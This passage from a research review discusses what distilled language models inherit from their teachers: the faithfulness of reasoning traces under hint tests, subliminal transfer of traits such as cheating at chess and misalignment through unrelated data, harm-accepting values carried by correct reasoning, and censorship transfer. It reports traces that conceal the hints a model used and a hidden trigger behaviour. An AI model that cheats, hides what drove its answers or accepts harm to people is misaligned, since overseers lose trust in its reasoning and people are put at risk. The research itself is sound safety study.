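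*DecIF* (2025) comes closer to a controlled comparison. Its researchers had Qwen3-32B write long-trace responses to synthetic instructions and trained several models on them. Although the traces were about following instructions, these students did worse on IFEval than students trained on direct responses. They did much better than those students on LiveBench, a broader benchmark. Ren and colleagues' answer-only student also outperformed their trace-trained one on IFEval.

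### Whether a trace explains the answer

A trace is faithful to the degree that it reflects what actually produced the answer. Researchers often test this by planting a hint. They ask a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with an addition such as "a professor thinks the answer is C". If the model switches to C, the hint probably influenced it, and a judge checks whether the trace mentions it:

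faithfulness = switched answers whose trace admits using the hint / all switched answers

If a hint changes 50 answers and 20 of those traces mention the hint, the measured faithfulness is 40%. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that this measure is too strict, because a trace can leave out the hint and still be faithful.

An earlier Anthropic study found that DeepSeek-R1 mentioned using the hint 39% of the time, according to *Lie to Me* (2026). *Lie to Me* found higher rates for open-weight reasoning models, but its overall figure was 69.7% or 82.6%, depending on the method of judging the traces. Results from different studies are therefore hard to compare. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) found that models often mention a hint in the trace but not in the answer, so a user who sees only the answer may never learn of it.

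A distilled student may do worse, because training rewards it for writing the teacher's words whether or not its own calculations match them. If the teacher writes "let me check it below 16", the student learns to write that too, even if it has already settled on 40 and will ignore the result. The maze models showed this kind of mismatch between trace and answer when they found correct paths after writing invalid searches. However, *The Kinetics of Reasoning* found that the mismatch closed late in training in small models trained from scratch, so it may partly result from stopping training too early.

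The best evidence on distilled students, however, shows that their traces influence their answers. *Analysing Chain of Thought Dynamics* (2025) asked models for an answer before and after reasoning. Distilled students changed their answer in 65% of cases, compared with 25% for instruction-tuned models and 24% for full reasoning models, and the change often corrected a mistake. But the students were also less certain before reasoning, which gave them more reason to change, and a trace can determine an answer without mentioning a hint the model used. *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (2026) says it is unclear whether distillation improves faithfulness or only usefulness. A direct test would give the same hints to two students trained from the same base model, one to reproduce a teacher's traces and the other to reason by reinforcement learning.

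### Traits hidden in unrelated data

A student can also acquire a trait that a reader couldn't find in the training text, as Cloud, Le and colleagues reported in *Subliminal Learning* (2025; published in *Nature* in 2026). *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the procedure. A teacher is told that it loves cats and continues lists of three-digit numbers, and a filter removes any response that contains anything else. A student trained on the numbers, without the teacher's instructions, then becomes more likely to name cats as its favourite animal. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues, 2026) reports that Cloud and colleagues also found that students inherited harmful tendencies from a misaligned teacher's numbers, code and reasoning traces.

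In the original experiments, this worked when the teacher and student came from the same starting model, but not between GPT-4.1 and a Qwen model. A simplified case shows why a shared start helps. Suppose a small parameter change, d, turned the starting model into the teacher. On the training prompts, the teacher's outputs then differ from the starting model's by about Jd, where the matrix J describes how outputs respond to small parameter changes. If a student with the same starting parameters takes one small gradient step of size η to reduce the squared difference, its own change is s = ηJᵀJd, and

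d · s = η|Jd|² ≥ 0

The student therefore never moves away from the teacher's change, whatever the prompts are about, though a particular trait may not transfer. A different starting model has a different J, so a student trained from one could move away from the teacher's change.

Later work found that a shared start makes a large difference but isn't necessary. For *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026), Tang, Anand and Paulo trained small models on number sequences from teachers that preferred a certain animal. When teacher and student were the same Pythia model, 97% of students developed a stronger preference than any control, typically by 35 percentage points. When the two had different starting parameters and saw their pretraining data in a different order, 19% did, typically by 0.8 points. Some preference transferred even between Pythia and OLMo models, which have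 different architectures. These results contradict the argument in *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) that a shared start is required.

The effect can be fragile. In one of Nief and colleagues' experiments, a Qwen student mentioned wolves in 50.4% of its answers when the system prompt matched the one used in training, but in only 12.9% without a system prompt (the original rate was 8.9%). They call the effect an artifact because it also depended on the LoRA rank and disappeared with full fine-tuning. But Tang and colleagues found transfer with full fine-tuning, at least in a very small model.

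Besides favourite animals, students can pick up a teacher's skills and its tendency to cheat from unrelated data. In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) trained a teacher to count letters, then had it answer ordinary requests unrelated to spelling. A student trained on those answers improved at counting letters from 27.3% to 59.8%, while a control trained on the original model's answers scored 26.6%. In another experiment, students trained on numbers from a teacher that cheated at chess tried to cheat in 58.3% of games, compared with 10.9% for the original model. All of these teachers and students shared a starting model.

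### Values carried by correct reasoning

Tang and Yen (2026), in *Imprinting*, used correct step-by-step answers to science and mathematics questions, which are much closer to a reasoning dataset than number lists are. They made two versions of Qwen3-32B, one more willing than the original to accept harm to people in pursuit of a goal and one less willing. All three models answered the same questions, and the researchers kept only the questions that all three got right. They then trained students from other model families on each set of answers.

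The test used workplace scenarios in which a model must choose between meeting its objective and avoiding a stated risk to people. The table gives the percentage of scenarios in which each student avoided the harm.

| Student | Harm-accepting teacher | Original teacher | Harm-avoiding teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 31.0 | 45.6 | 58.7 |
| Granite-4.1-8B | 28.1 | 44.7 | 51.5 |

The control is the original teacher rather than a student trained without traces, which is the right choice for isolating the teacher's values. The effect was weaker with teachers built from a Mistral model, and Granite showed almost none. The students' willingness to answer openly harmful requests didn't consistently follow their teachers' values.

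Part of the signal is in the roughly 2% of positions where the two teachers would have chosen different next tokens, often ordinary words such as "how" or "rather". Leaving those tokens out of the loss reduced the gap between the two Granite students from 23.5 points to 9.5, and between the Qwen students from 27.7 to 19.6. Leaving out the same number of random tokens had little effect. Having another model rewrite the answers didn't remove the gap, so a builder can't rely on inspection or paraphrasing to remove a teacher's values.

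Later safety training on preferred and rejected responses made the students more likely to avoid harm, though students of the harm-accepting teacher still avoided it less often than the others. Ordinary fine-tuning on safety data instead cut harm avoidance to between 3% and 8%.

On-policy distillation can also pass on unintended traits. Askin and colleagues found that it passed on misalignment more strongly than fine-tuning did when teacher and student shared a starting model. In Tang and Yen's experiments across model families, it also passed on the teacher's values, but the gaps were only 7 to 9 points.

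### Political censorship

Many open datasets come from R1, a Chinese model that avoids some political subjects, so they are a natural test of whether students inherit a teacher's values. *Information Suppression in Large Language Models* (2025) found that R1's traces on censored topics usually contained far more of the sensitive keywords than its final answers, so a trace can be less censored than the answer.

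*R1dacted* (2025) tested all six of DeepSeek's R1 students on 10,030 prompts about censored topics and found censorship in only a very small share of the responses. The researchers think the training data may have included a few censored examples. They had no control model trained without the reasoning traces, but this matters less because there was so little censorship to explain.

A company study reached a similar conclusion. In *What a Distilled Model Inherits From Its Teacher*, Yu, Mamidanna and Gorlla (2026) trained OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b on financial reasoning from DeepSeek V4 Flash. They paired questions about China with similar ones about other countries, for example matching the Great Leap Forward famine with the Holodomor, and used four judge models to score the answers for censorship from 0 to 100. The teacher scored 45 points higher on the Chinese topics than on the others. The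 gap was −1.4 points for the student, 0.4 for gpt-oss-120b before this training and 0.3 for a control trained on its own corrected reasoning. The researchers' company, CTGT, develops the distilled models and so has an interest in the result, but it published the prompts and evaluation code.

These findings don't necessarily conflict with Tang and Yen's. Censorship appears only on certain topics, which rarely come up in finance or mathematics questions, while a teacher's attitude to risk may affect its wording more widely. Dubiński and colleagues also found that a triggered behaviour transferred only partially. Their teacher answered in French whenever a prompt contained a female name, but the student did so for only 23.5% of such prompts, even though it started from the same model as the teacher and learned from the teacher's token probabilities. A reasoning dataset with many questions about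 Chinese history or politics would be a harder test of whether censorship transfers.
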